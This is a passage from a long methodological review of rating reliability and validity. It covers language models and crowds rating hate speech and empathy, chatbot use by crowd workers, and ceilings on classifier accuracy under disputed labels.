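A scale built from the models' answers alone put the comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. A measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so the reliability of the human scores for these comments should be at least about $0.916^2 = 0.84$. However, the researchers chose comments on which at least 75% of raters agreed about the targeted group, and these may be easier to rate. The corpus has also been public for years, so some models may have seen the ratings in training, which would make the errors in the two scales related.

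The scales differed more in spacing than in order. The gaps between dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much wider on the models' scale, evidently because the models had a higher threshold for answering yes to the severe questions. Rasch scales also place items further apart when raters are more consistent, but that would have widened the gaps at the lower end too, and the spacing of disrespect, attack and insult was similar on both scales.

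Two comments illustrate this. One tells an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language, and 65% of human raters but only 22% of the models rated it dehumanising. Another describes violence against disabled people. About 88% of each group rated it violent, but when asked whether it was genocidal, meaning that it called for the deliberate killing of a large group of people, 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models answered yes. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models answered the severe questions more literally, which may bring them closer to the written definition than the humans were.

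In a second analysis, the researchers fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they gave high ratings more readily. They were especially likely to label a comment hate speech outright. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity tended to rise with scores on a general capability index (a correlation of 0.52), though models from the same company are hardly independent.

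The clearest problem the study found was with the answer options. Most questions had five options and therefore four thresholds, each of which should be higher than the one before. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in no consistent order. For example, a question with three options might have thresholds of 1 and then −1. When the item score, difficulty and severity sum to zero, the probabilities of the three answers are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The middle answer is never the most likely for any comment, so raters mostly choose one end or the other.

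Agreement coefficients don't detect this problem, because raters can agree with each other while using five options as little more than a yes or no. The models did this on the violence question, yet their alpha on the 70 reference comments was 0.758, higher than the 0.697 for humans. The form is probably at fault, since the Berkeley team had already merged the human answers to the same three questions into two categories to make them fit.

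Most models became more severe when Sachdeva and Boudol put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, although the change was clear only for the four models with the lowest capability scores. For one of these, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by 46%.

The models' severity also varied with the group that a comment targeted. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol treat this as a sensitivity of the models. But their analysis held the human scores fixed, so any difference counted as a difference in the models. The results would have looked the same if the American crowd had been unusually lenient in rating comments about Muslims.

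### Is there one dimension, and one severity per person?

Combining all ten questions into a single score assumes that they measure the same thing. Kennedy and colleagues estimated the correlation between the reactions underlying each pair of questions. These correlations should not depend on how rare each answer was. Violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, and insult and disrespect at 0.89. If one dimension explained all the answers, the correlations of violence and genocide with insult and disrespect would average about $\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.89} = 0.91$.

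Sachdeva and colleagues report that the questions about violence and genocide correlated only weakly with the remaining questions. They used rank correlations of average ratings, which depend on rarity, so part of the weakness comes from the small number of violent comments. The gap is still large, which makes sense because a comment can urge violence in polite language or be insulting without threatening anyone. Two comments with the same score may therefore be hateful in different ways, and a platform that removes threats but tolerates insults would need the answers to each question.

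The model also assumes that a rater's severity is the same for every subject. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues tested this assumption on the same corpus in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), using methods related to differential item functioning. They estimated severity separately for comments about different racial groups and added terms for the combination of rater and target. After allowing for how hateful each comment was, they found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group.

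Subtracting each rater's average severity doesn't remove differences in how severely raters judge comments about their own group. Suppose raters are 0.5 points less severe on comments about their own group. Even after the adjustment, a comment will score about half a point higher if all its raters belong to the targeted group than if none do. In a crowd that is over 80% White, most comments about other racial groups will have few raters from the targeted group. Researchers can add a term for each combination of rater group and target group, but they then have to decide which group's severity to use for the published score.

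### Must the data fit the model?

Sachdeva and Boudol explain that followers of Rasch treat poor model fit as information about the questions, the raters or the construct, and revise those instead of the model. Elsewhere in statistics, researchers usually respond to poor fit by trying a more flexible model.

The usual flexible alternative adds a slope, $\lambda_r$, which measures how strongly a rater's answers depend on the item score. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds of a yes become $\lambda_r(\theta_i - s_r)$. Suppose two raters both have a severity of 0, with slopes of 2 and 0.5. Their probabilities of saying yes are 0.88 and 0.62 for a comment with a score of 1, and 0.12 and 0.38 for a comment with a score of −1. The first rater is more lenient on the first comment and stricter on the second, so neither rater can be called stricter overall. Kennedy and colleagues rejected such models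 for this reason. In a Rasch model, the difference between two raters' log-odds is the same for every comment, which makes it possible to subtract severity.

The Rasch model assumes that every question has a slope of 1. This was a reasonable approximation for the ten questions, whose slopes ranged from 0.87 to 1.12 when the team estimated them. But the team had removed more raters and merged answer options over a series of four analyses, so the good fit is partly a result of that selection.

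A flexible model avoids some of this because it can keep a careless rater and give their answers little weight. But it also gives a slope near zero to a dissenter whose views are unrelated to the main scale, just as Dawid and Skene's model gives them a high error rate and the Rasch model gives them a high infit. None of the three methods can reliably distinguish such a dissenter from a careless rater, because each compares raters with a single order of items.

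### The "noisy sensor" criticism

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, see this as a general failing of the field. They reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and criticise what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which statistical models mistake cultural pluralism for random error. They also report that crowd workers who fear losing pay suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants. No model of the ratings could detect that, because the resulting agreement looks real. (The Berkeley project paid everyone, including those whose answers it discarded.)

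The example of the religious jokes shows that the mistake is possible, but the review doesn't establish how common it is, because it groups papers by theme without reanalysing any ratings. Its main example under this heading is a set of medical images in which hospital logos gave clues to the diagnosis, which is a flaw in the images rather than a misreading of raters. A better example is a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of toxicity verdicts. One remedy the review lists is a version of Dawid and Skene's model that keeps probabilities instead of a single label. If that version still assumes one true class, it wouldn't help with the jokes, because the probabilities there are 0 and 1.

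Treating every disagreement between raters as a difference in perspective would mistake many slips of attention for real views. In the retests by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed their own answers on contested items so often that noise could account for most of the disagreement. When each person rates an item once, a model can identify a distinct view only if several raters share it.

### More than one answer key

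Anthropologists and psychologists developed cultural consensus theory in the 1980s to work out a community's shared beliefs when the researcher doesn't know the answers. The simplest version assumes that there is one answer key and that people differ in how well they know it. Two people's answers then resemble each other only because both resemble the key. If one person's answers correlate at 0.7 with the key and another's at 0.6, their answers should correlate with each other at $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. Much stronger correlations than this within groups of people suggest that there is more than one key.

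Later versions allow for several keys. A rater's reaction to item $i$ is then

$$Y_{ir} = T_{g(r),i} + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

where $g(r)$ is the group that rater $r$ belongs to, $T_{g(r),i}$ is that group's shared answer for the item, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is error. The model works out the groups from the answers, without using nationality or any other trait. If people in Miami and New York rated the snowfall in their own city, a single key would fall somewhere in between and make everyone look ill-informed. With two keys, both groups are right. In the example of the jokes, a second key would reduce the three devout raters' errors from 20 each to none.

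Cucco and colleagues applied a related model to real ratings, in which ten people each judged whether 3,000 comments about immigration were racist. Alpha was only 0.389, and the number of comments that a rater called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. Differences in severity alone could produce this much disagreement. Even if the strictest and most lenient raters had ranked the comments identically, their kappa would be only 0.23.

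Differences in severity explained only part of the disagreement. The model gave each rater a slope and a threshold, and estimated the number of rater groups from the data. There were two groups, each with its own scale of how racist the comments were, and the two scales correlated at 0.60. The groups disagreed mainly about politically charged language, which some raters considered opinion and others considered hateful.

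Ten people are too few to show how common either view is in any population. The model also places each rater in exactly one group, so it would separate raters into groups even if their opinions varied gradually.

This design also needs many ratings per person. Cucco and colleagues had each rater judge all 3,000 comments, while raters in the Berkeley project each saw 26, which is very little evidence for sorting people by outlook. A shared answer key doesn't necessarily reflect a shared culture. If several raters saved time by flagging every comment with a swear word, the model could assign them their own key, just as it would for people with a common moral outlook.

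## Comparison with experts, outcomes and the intended concept

Statistical models of ratings can't detect errors that all raters share. Finding those errors requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as experts' judgements, later events or the definition of the quality that the crowd was supposed to judge.

In the first section's model, such errors are inside the item part, $a_i$. Suppose that part consists of the construct, with variance $\sigma^2_c$, and an unrelated shared error, with variance $\sigma^2_b$. If $\sigma^2_E$ is the variance of everything else in a single rating, the mean of $k$ ratings has this correlation with the construct:

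$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_E/k}}$$

If shared error makes up 0.4 of the item variance of 1.0 in the invented example, a single rating correlates with the construct at 0.45, the mean of five ratings at 0.65, and the mean of an unlimited number at 0.77. Reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.71 to 1 over the same range. High reliability therefore doesn't establish validity, although low reliability limits it. If shared error made up all of the item variance, the reliabilities would be the same, but every correlation with the construct would be zero.

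Teams sometimes improve agreement between labellers by giving up part of what they wanted to measure. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a team that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team labelled whole exchanges instead of single sentences because it expected better agreement. A stereotype that came up five times in one exchange therefore counted once, although hearing it five times probably affects a jury more than hearing it once.

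### Content, convergent and predictive validity

Ratings have content validity if they cover the whole concept. In Empathetic Dialogues, a 2018 collection of conversations, crowd workers answered a single question about empathy, whether the replies showed an understanding of the other person's feelings. A reply can show this understanding and still give unwanted advice or turn to the replier's own troubles. Lend an Ear, a newer rating form, has separate questions about these two problems.

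Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same or a related quality. Han and colleagues, for example, compared ratings of product reviews with the reviewers' own star ratings. Few crowd ratings have such a convenient second measure. Researchers could compare one dataset with another, but only if both define the concept, and Harvey and colleagues cite a review of text collections labelled for negation that found a third of the collections had no guidelines.

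Ratings have predictive validity if they predict the outcomes they should. Perspective's definition of toxicity includes an outcome, someone leaving the discussion, so a predictive test would compare how often people leave after comments with high and low ratings. Some researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues used an easier test and regarded labels as valid if a model trained on them was accurate. But a model can learn to predict a crowd's reaction to swear words very accurately, so passing that test shows only that the labels follow some pattern.

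### Who judges empathy best?

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by experts, crowd workers and language models of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, 50 from each. Each collection had its own rating form, and the four forms had 21 questions in total. Three communication experts each rated all 200 conversations. The crowd ratings came from the original collections, except for one collection, Lend an Ear, for which the researchers recruited 150 people on Prolific. Three language models also rated the conversations, and the main results are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

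The table shows weighted kappa, which here penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, for seven of the 21 questions. The first column of figures gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other two compare the experts' median rating with the model and with the crowd's mean.

| Question (rating form) | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
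| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experience (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Expressing warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicating an understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

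Experts agreed most about features visible in the text, such as advice and questions, and less about whether the supporter had shown understanding. Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd.

The comparison with an additional expert makes the model look better than it is. The 0.58 is the agreement between one expert and another, while the 0.60 is the agreement between the model and the median of three experts, which is less noisy than a single expert's rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.58 would agree with their pooled rating at about 0.67. The model's prompt also included three conversations scored by the experts, an advantage that the crowd workers in the three older collections did not have. The model did hardly better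 than the crowd at judging whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, which matters a great deal when a chatbot talks to a distressed person.

The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and one had trained with another, which may have raised their agreement.

The crowd's 0.33 has several causes. One is noise, because EPITOME has one rater per conversation and the other collections mostly have two to four. Another is leniency, since the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Crowd workers also interpreted some replies differently from the experts. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter remarked that everybody wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it turned a personal difficulty into a universal one. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought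 it encouraged elaboration, and one thought it demonstrated understanding.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) later found the same order of agreement on other subjects. Its 165 American participants each labelled 20 texts from one of 14 published studies, and they agreed with the studies' human coders less than language models did.

Experts are not always the right standard, though. Most questions on the Perceived Empathy form ask how a reply would make its recipient feel, for example whether they would feel understood, and the recipient is the best judge of that. Recipients had reported their own feelings for six of the nine questions, and these reports are the only outcome that anyone measured. The crowd's ratings agreed with them more closely than the experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

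Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both gave generous ratings out of politeness, so their ratings would look alike even if the crowd had no real insight. This is possible because weighted kappa also counts it as disagreement when one group rates higher overall. If the experts had ranked the replies in the same order as the recipients but scored each one two standard deviations lower, kappa would be only 0.33. A rank correlation would help to distinguish shared generosity from real insight.

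### What accuracy scores hid

Studies of language models as judges often treat experts' labels as the truth and report an F1 score. For each category, F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that the judge finds, and researchers average these scores across categories. F1 can be misleading when comparing scales with different numbers of points. Experts agreed less on EPITOME's three-point scale than on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, with mean weighted kappas of 0.46 and 0.60, yet their own average F1 was twice as high on EPITOME (63.9 out of 100, compared with 32.0).

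Part of the difference is due to chance. Random guessing among equally common categories would give an F1 of about 33 with three categories and 14 with seven. The rest comes mainly from near misses, which F1 treats like any other error. Suppose one rater's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 7, and each of a second rater's scores is one point higher or lower. The two never match, so F1 is zero, but weighted kappa is about 0.86.

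Converting the scale to yes or no lets some slightly different ratings count as agreement, but the result then depends on which scores the researcher counts as a yes. One expert's F1 against the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted was 16.4 on the full scale, but ranged from 45 to 94.7 with two categories, depending on the cutoff. Like raw agreement, F1 can also be high merely because one category is very common.

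The experts agreed fairly well on each of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, but kappa doesn't show whether the questions measure different things. On eight of them, about 90% or more of the variation in the experts' answers was predictable from their answers to the other questions. Like the raters of film recommendations, the experts seem to have formed one overall impression.

### Trustworthy faces

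People form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness within a tenth of a second, and others usually share it. *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality* reports a Cronbach's alpha between 0.98 and 0.99 for judgements of trustworthiness, attractiveness and typicality. Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the raters' mean score, ignoring whether some raters are consistently harsher than others. The study's tests imply about 40 raters for each quality. With that many raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.98 even if two people's ratings correlate at only 0.55. A correlation of 0.55 is still higher than most of the figures for toxicity.

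Agreement like this makes judgements of faces useful for training models. In 2022, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a model on more than a million judgements of about 1,000 faces, covering 34 qualities that included trustworthiness. The model predicts how people will judge a face. It could not have learned to recognise honest people from those judgements, because the faces were computer-generated and did not show real people.

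Researchers can compare judgements of photographs of real people with those people's behaviour. *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth* cites earlier research in which men largely agreed about which women looked faithful, but their judgements were not accurate. In its own experiments, men did better than chance at picking the woman who had reported no affairs from a pair of photographs, but showed no accuracy when they rated the women one at a time.

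The positive result is narrow because the men knew that one woman in each pair was more faithful, which nobody knows about two strangers, and because the researchers had only a small set of pairs. Crowd workers usually rate faces one at a time, and the men's judgements were no use in that format. A classifier trained on such ratings could predict very well how faithful people look to raters and still fail to detect actual faithfulness.

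The agreement probably comes from something simpler than trustworthiness. *Can I Trust This Person?* (Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) cites the psychologist Alexander Todorov's proposal that trustworthiness ratings may reflect a general evaluation of the face, since they correlate highly with other judgements. It also notes that people rely on such impressions even when better evidence is available. Looking trustworthy can therefore have consequences, and the ratings may be a valid measure of how trustworthy someone looks, but they are not a measure of character.

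### Five reasons for a bad label

A comparison with experts or outcomes can show that labels are wrong but not why. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble. The table applies them to the comment from the first section, "That's a stupid argument, but go on".

| Source | What might go wrong with this comment | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater clicks without reading it | Retrain raters, give feedback or remove some of them |
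| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say whether insulting an argument counts | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The rater can't see the remark it answers | Prepare the data differently or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Raters disagree about how rude "stupid" is | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Rater identity | A language model answered in place of a person | Remove raters from outside the intended group |

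Removing raters who disagree does not make a comment's rating more reliable if nobody could judge the comment without its context, and it may leave people unpaid for honest work. An extra answer option such as "cannot tell" would help identify these comments.

Stricter instructions are the remedy for both ambiguity and subjectivity, though they are a more convincing remedy for ambiguity. They can make people agree on what counts as "stupid", but only by replacing their own reactions with the developer's. This is an improvement if the developer wants to enforce a written policy, but a loss if the aim is to learn what readers find rude. Harvey and colleagues suggest using retests to tell whether disagreement comes from ambiguity or subjectivity, but researchers hardly ever report retests, and Abercrombie and colleagues could not validate them for this purpose.

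The categories come from 132 publications as well as the interviews, so they don't depend only on ten people's experience. The interviews add detail about decisions that papers leave out, such as how much text to label at once. All ten participants were researchers in North America, half had worked on legal data, and they were deliberately chosen for their varied experience. Such a sample can show that a problem occurs and how it arises, but not how common it is. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, a practice that none of them mentioned could exist in a quarter of all teams. All ten had labelled data themselves, but none was speaking as a full-time crowd worker, who might have explained some of the "errors" differently.

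### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Two of the interviewees had trouble keeping language models out of crowd work. The best measurement of how often workers use them is in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026). They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but only 1.0% of submissions involved it. Roughly half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which Prolific's detector doesn't check because it covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions that they approved or rejected.

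Sehgal and colleagues used a language model to decide which chats had contributed to an answer. It can't have missed much ChatGPT use, because only 1.8% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. Use of other chatbots is a bigger gap in the data, since three quarters of the workers also used one and the study didn't see those chats. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from just 21 people. In a labelling project where a few people each judge thousands of items, one such worker could affect a large part of the data.

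The platform matters even more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copied questions, pasted answers and admissions. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. These signs don't prove AI use, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study of a different problem, surveys that chatbots complete by themselves. The study estimated that chatbots completed about 16% of surveys on Mechanical Turk, the only platform where this was a serious concern.

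Xu and Malkin found that the written answers of participants they had flagged resembled one another more than other participants' did. The flagged participants were also less accurate on a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly, so many probably clicked through such questions without using a chatbot or paying much attention. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so these are largely comparisons between two platforms.

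Paid specialists also use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors had lost their jobs for this. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had seen signs of language models in their data. That figure doesn't measure how many answers were affected, and it concerns text rather than ratings.

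Showing crowd workers a model's labels can change the labels they choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five workers mark the themes in each quote from conversations about health in New York. Without help, the five workers unanimously chose 8% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 38% when the form already had those labels highlighted. In one version with suggestions, the workers' majority labels marked 19 of the 200 quotes as being about basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with four when workers judged alone. GPT-4's average F1, measured against the workers' labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels were the same.

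Suppose that half the ratings in the invented example come from one language model, with the same average and spread as people's ratings. The model always gives an item the same score, and its scores correlate at 0.6 with the human consensus, about as well as one person's do (0.58). The agreement between two ratings then rises from 0.33 to 0.51, and the reliability of the mean of five rises from 0.71 to 0.84, but the correlation between that mean and the human consensus falls from 0.85 to 0.76. Averaging partly cancels different people's errors but not the model's, which are the same every time, like the shared error at the start of this section. The same mechanism applies when workers secretly use a chatbot, though the effect would usually be weaker because they may choose different models or change the answers.

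A better model would do less harm to the average. If its scores correlated at 0.8 with the human consensus, the mean of five ratings would be about as accurate as before. The ratings would still understate how much people disagree. A retest wouldn't expose the problem, because a worker who asks the same model the same question will usually get the same answer.

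## Classifiers trained and tested on disputed labels

A trained classifier gives the same text the same score every time until somebody retrains it. It would do so even if its training labels had been assigned at random, so its consistency is not evidence that the labels were reliable. Judging the score requires knowing which parts of the ratings it reflects.

### Which errors a classifier learns

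Training adjusts a classifier until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels on average. If the measure of closeness is squared error, the best prediction for a text $x$ is the average label $Y$ that such texts receive:

$$f(x) = E[Y \mid x]$$

Variation in the ratings that is unrelated to the text averages out over many comments. Suppose 10,000 comments contain the word "stupid" and a different person rates each one. A single rating in the invented example has a variance of 3.0, so the average for these comments has a standard error of $\sqrt{3.0/10{,}000} = 0.017$. But if the whole crowd rates comments with that word 0.4 points too high, the average stays 0.4 points too high however many comments there are. The classifier learns this error and applies it to every new comment that contains the word, including "I felt stupid".

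With yes-or-no labels, careless errors do little harm if they are equally common in both directions. Suppose a share $p$ of raters consider a certain type of comment toxic, but everyone ticks the wrong box 15% of the time. The share of toxic labels is then $0.15 + 0.7p$. The classifier's scores move towards 0.5 but stay in the same order, and a score of 0.5 still means that raters are evenly split. If raters instead miss 30% of what they would consider toxic and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, the share is $0.05 + 0.65p$. The score then reaches 0.5 only when about 69% of raters consider the comment toxic, so inattention makes the classifier consistently lenient.

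### Stereotypes in labels and in mistakes

Attitudes to social groups could produce shared errors of this kind. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) looked for such errors in labels from ordinary people and trained raters, and among a classifier's mistakes.

In the first study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each of eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on intelligence, friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness. They then labelled 56 disputed posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. For each extra point people gave a group for intelligence on an eight-point scale, they applied 3% more hate labels to posts about it, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. The other three ratings made no detectable difference.

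The second study used 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants. Nobody had asked the assistants about their stereotypes, so the researchers estimated stereotypes from word vectors, which represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. They measured how close each group's name was to words for competence and warmth. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores on either quality. They also gave fewer hate labels to posts about groups with high competence scores, the opposite of what ordinary participants had done.

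Finally, the researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on a random 80% of the posts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. False alarms and misses were more common for groups that scored low on competence and warmth. The classifier flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist".

These results show an association between mistakes and word vectors, but the labels may not be the cause. BERT could have learned stereotypes from the large body of ordinary text it was first trained on. Disagreement among raters could also explain the association. If raters often disagree about posts on a certain group, the majority label is harder to predict, and even an unbiased classifier will appear to make more mistakes of both kinds. A better test would be to train the same model separately on labels from people with different stereotypes.

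The size of the effect is also unclear. The paper reports that false alarms fell by about 20% per point of competence, but the highest competence score of any group's name was 0.22. If a "point" is one unit on that scale, going from 0 to 0.22 would reduce false alarms by only about 5%. Each post appeared in about 20 of the 100 tests, and counting every appearance as new evidence could make the standard errors up to 4.5 times too small. The link between competence and false alarms would still be statistically significant after that correction, but the link between warmth and misses would not.

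### The best possible test score

Noisy labels also limit how well a classifier can do in a test. Suppose a classifier predicts the item part of every rating perfectly, and developers compare it with the mean of $k$ ratings. The noise in that mean is unrelated to the item part, so the covariance between the two is just the item variance, $\sigma_T^2$. If $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of the crowd mean, the correlation is

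$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_M} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_M} = \sqrt{\rho_k}$$

In the invented example, the mean of five ratings has a reliability of 0.71, so the highest correlation a classifier could have with it, even if the classifier were perfect, is $\sqrt{0.71} \approx 0.85$. The mean from a second crowd of five would correlate with it at only 0.71, because that mean is noisy too. A classifier can therefore exceed the agreement between people, which many papers treat as an upper limit.

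A single person's rating matches the crowd even less well, correlating with the mean of five other people's ratings at $1.0/\sqrt{3.0 \times 1.4} = 0.49$. A classifier can easily exceed this without being a better judge, because training on many people's labels averages out their personal views and lapses.

Suppose again that the item variance is 1.0, with 0.6 coming from the construct and 0.4 from an error that all raters share, such as overreacting to swearing. A classifier that reproduces the shared error in full, but only 30% of each difference in the construct, correlates with the crowd mean at 0.73. However, its correlation with the construct is 0.34, lower than the 0.45 for a single rater.

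*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that Resnick and colleagues proposed, the number of raters it would take to match a classifier's test score. In this example it would take nearly six, although the classifier performs worse than a single rater.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Majority labels hide this limit because a comment that 60% of raters call toxic is labeled toxic, with no record of the disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wanted to test classifiers against individual raters' opinions without counting accidental errors as opinions. They defined a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

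The method starts with repeat ratings. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability $p$, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of changed answers is $r = 2p(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Each comment had few people who rated it twice, so the researchers pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people changed their answer in 29.1% of repeat ratings, which makes $p$ about 0.176.

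The next step removes the slips from the observed share of toxic labels, $q$:

$$q^* = \frac{q-p}{1-2p}$$

If six of ten raters called a comment toxic, the estimated share who really hold that view is $(0.60-0.176)/(1-0.352) = 0.65$. The researchers then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and calculated the usual performance measures against all ten labels.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, which include 100,696 repeat labels. They trained a classifier of a type popular in a public competition on these data and measured its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It fell from 0.973 with majority labels to 0.726 with primary labels. (The paper's abstract gives a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but that compares the best published classifier with a perfect predictor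 of the majority.)

Precision, the share of flagged labels that were toxic, fell only slightly, from 0.527 to 0.514. Recall, the share of toxic labels that the classifier caught, fell from 0.827 to 0.499. A classifier that always predicted the majority's label would have a recall of only 0.494, because about half of the stable "toxic" judgements were about comments that most raters considered acceptable.

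The table shows how such a perfect predictor would do on five tasks. It would score 100% against majority labels on all of them.

| Task | Measure | Against all individual labels | After removing slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small images | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
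| Meanings of ambiguous words | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Gordon and colleagues call these the highest scores any classifier could achieve. That is true for accuracy but not for ROC AUC, because their perfect predictor outputs only yes or no. It gives the same score to a comment that 5% of people find toxic and one that 45% do. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would get an ROC AUC above 0.734.

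The correction for slips is also only partial. In 2,662 cases, someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could take that person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The method's estimated slip rate of 11.2% was close to the 10.1% observed in these cases. But the correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured with ordinary labels and accuracy measured with primary labels, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC.

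Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that treating every dissenting label as a full error may also be too harsh, because a rater might accept either answer. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, 225 people judged fictitious classifiers that sorted shopping requests into laptops and jackets. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but people thought a classifier was more accurate when it made its mistakes on sentences that were harder to classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". That sentence is ambiguous, though, and someone who finds a comment offensive may be less willing to accept the opposite verdict.

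### Ceilings that move with the estimator

Where they had no repeat ratings, Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's labels from those of similar raters and counted the errors as slips. On the toxicity data, this raised the perfect predictor's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. The estimated ceiling therefore depends heavily on the method.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, used GoEmotions, a public collection of texts with emotion labels, to estimate how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable because people disagree. If a share $p_{\max,i}$ of all possible raters would choose the most popular label for text $i$, no classifier can predict a random rater's label for that text with an error below $1-p_{\max,i}$.

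GoEmotions has only about 3.4 raters per text, which makes these shares hard to estimate. If people are evenly split between joy and surprise, three raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the more popular label gets an average share of 75%. The unavoidable error then appears to be 25%, when it is really 50%. Statistical corrections for small samples raise the error estimate, and removing careless labels can lower it.

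With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the main classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. The estimated unavoidable error was 25.8% without corrections and 39.1% with a strong correction for small samples. A deliberately cautious estimate, which removed noise but did not correct for small samples, gave 15.0% when Inoshita estimated the ceiling from one half of the raters and tested the classifier on the other half.

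The estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103% across these methods and two groupings of the emotions. A share above 100% is impossible, so at least one estimate must be too high. After further checks, Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. A developer could use the same data to argue that the classifier had plenty of room for improvement or that it had none.

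Three other classifiers of the same general type, including a larger one, had similar error rates, between 38.2% and 41.9%. All were trained on the same collection, so either the labels or that type of classifier could be limiting accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, the only chatbot in the comparison, had a higher error rate of 52.6%, but it is an old, small model and was given only eight examples.

### Predicting the split or the rater

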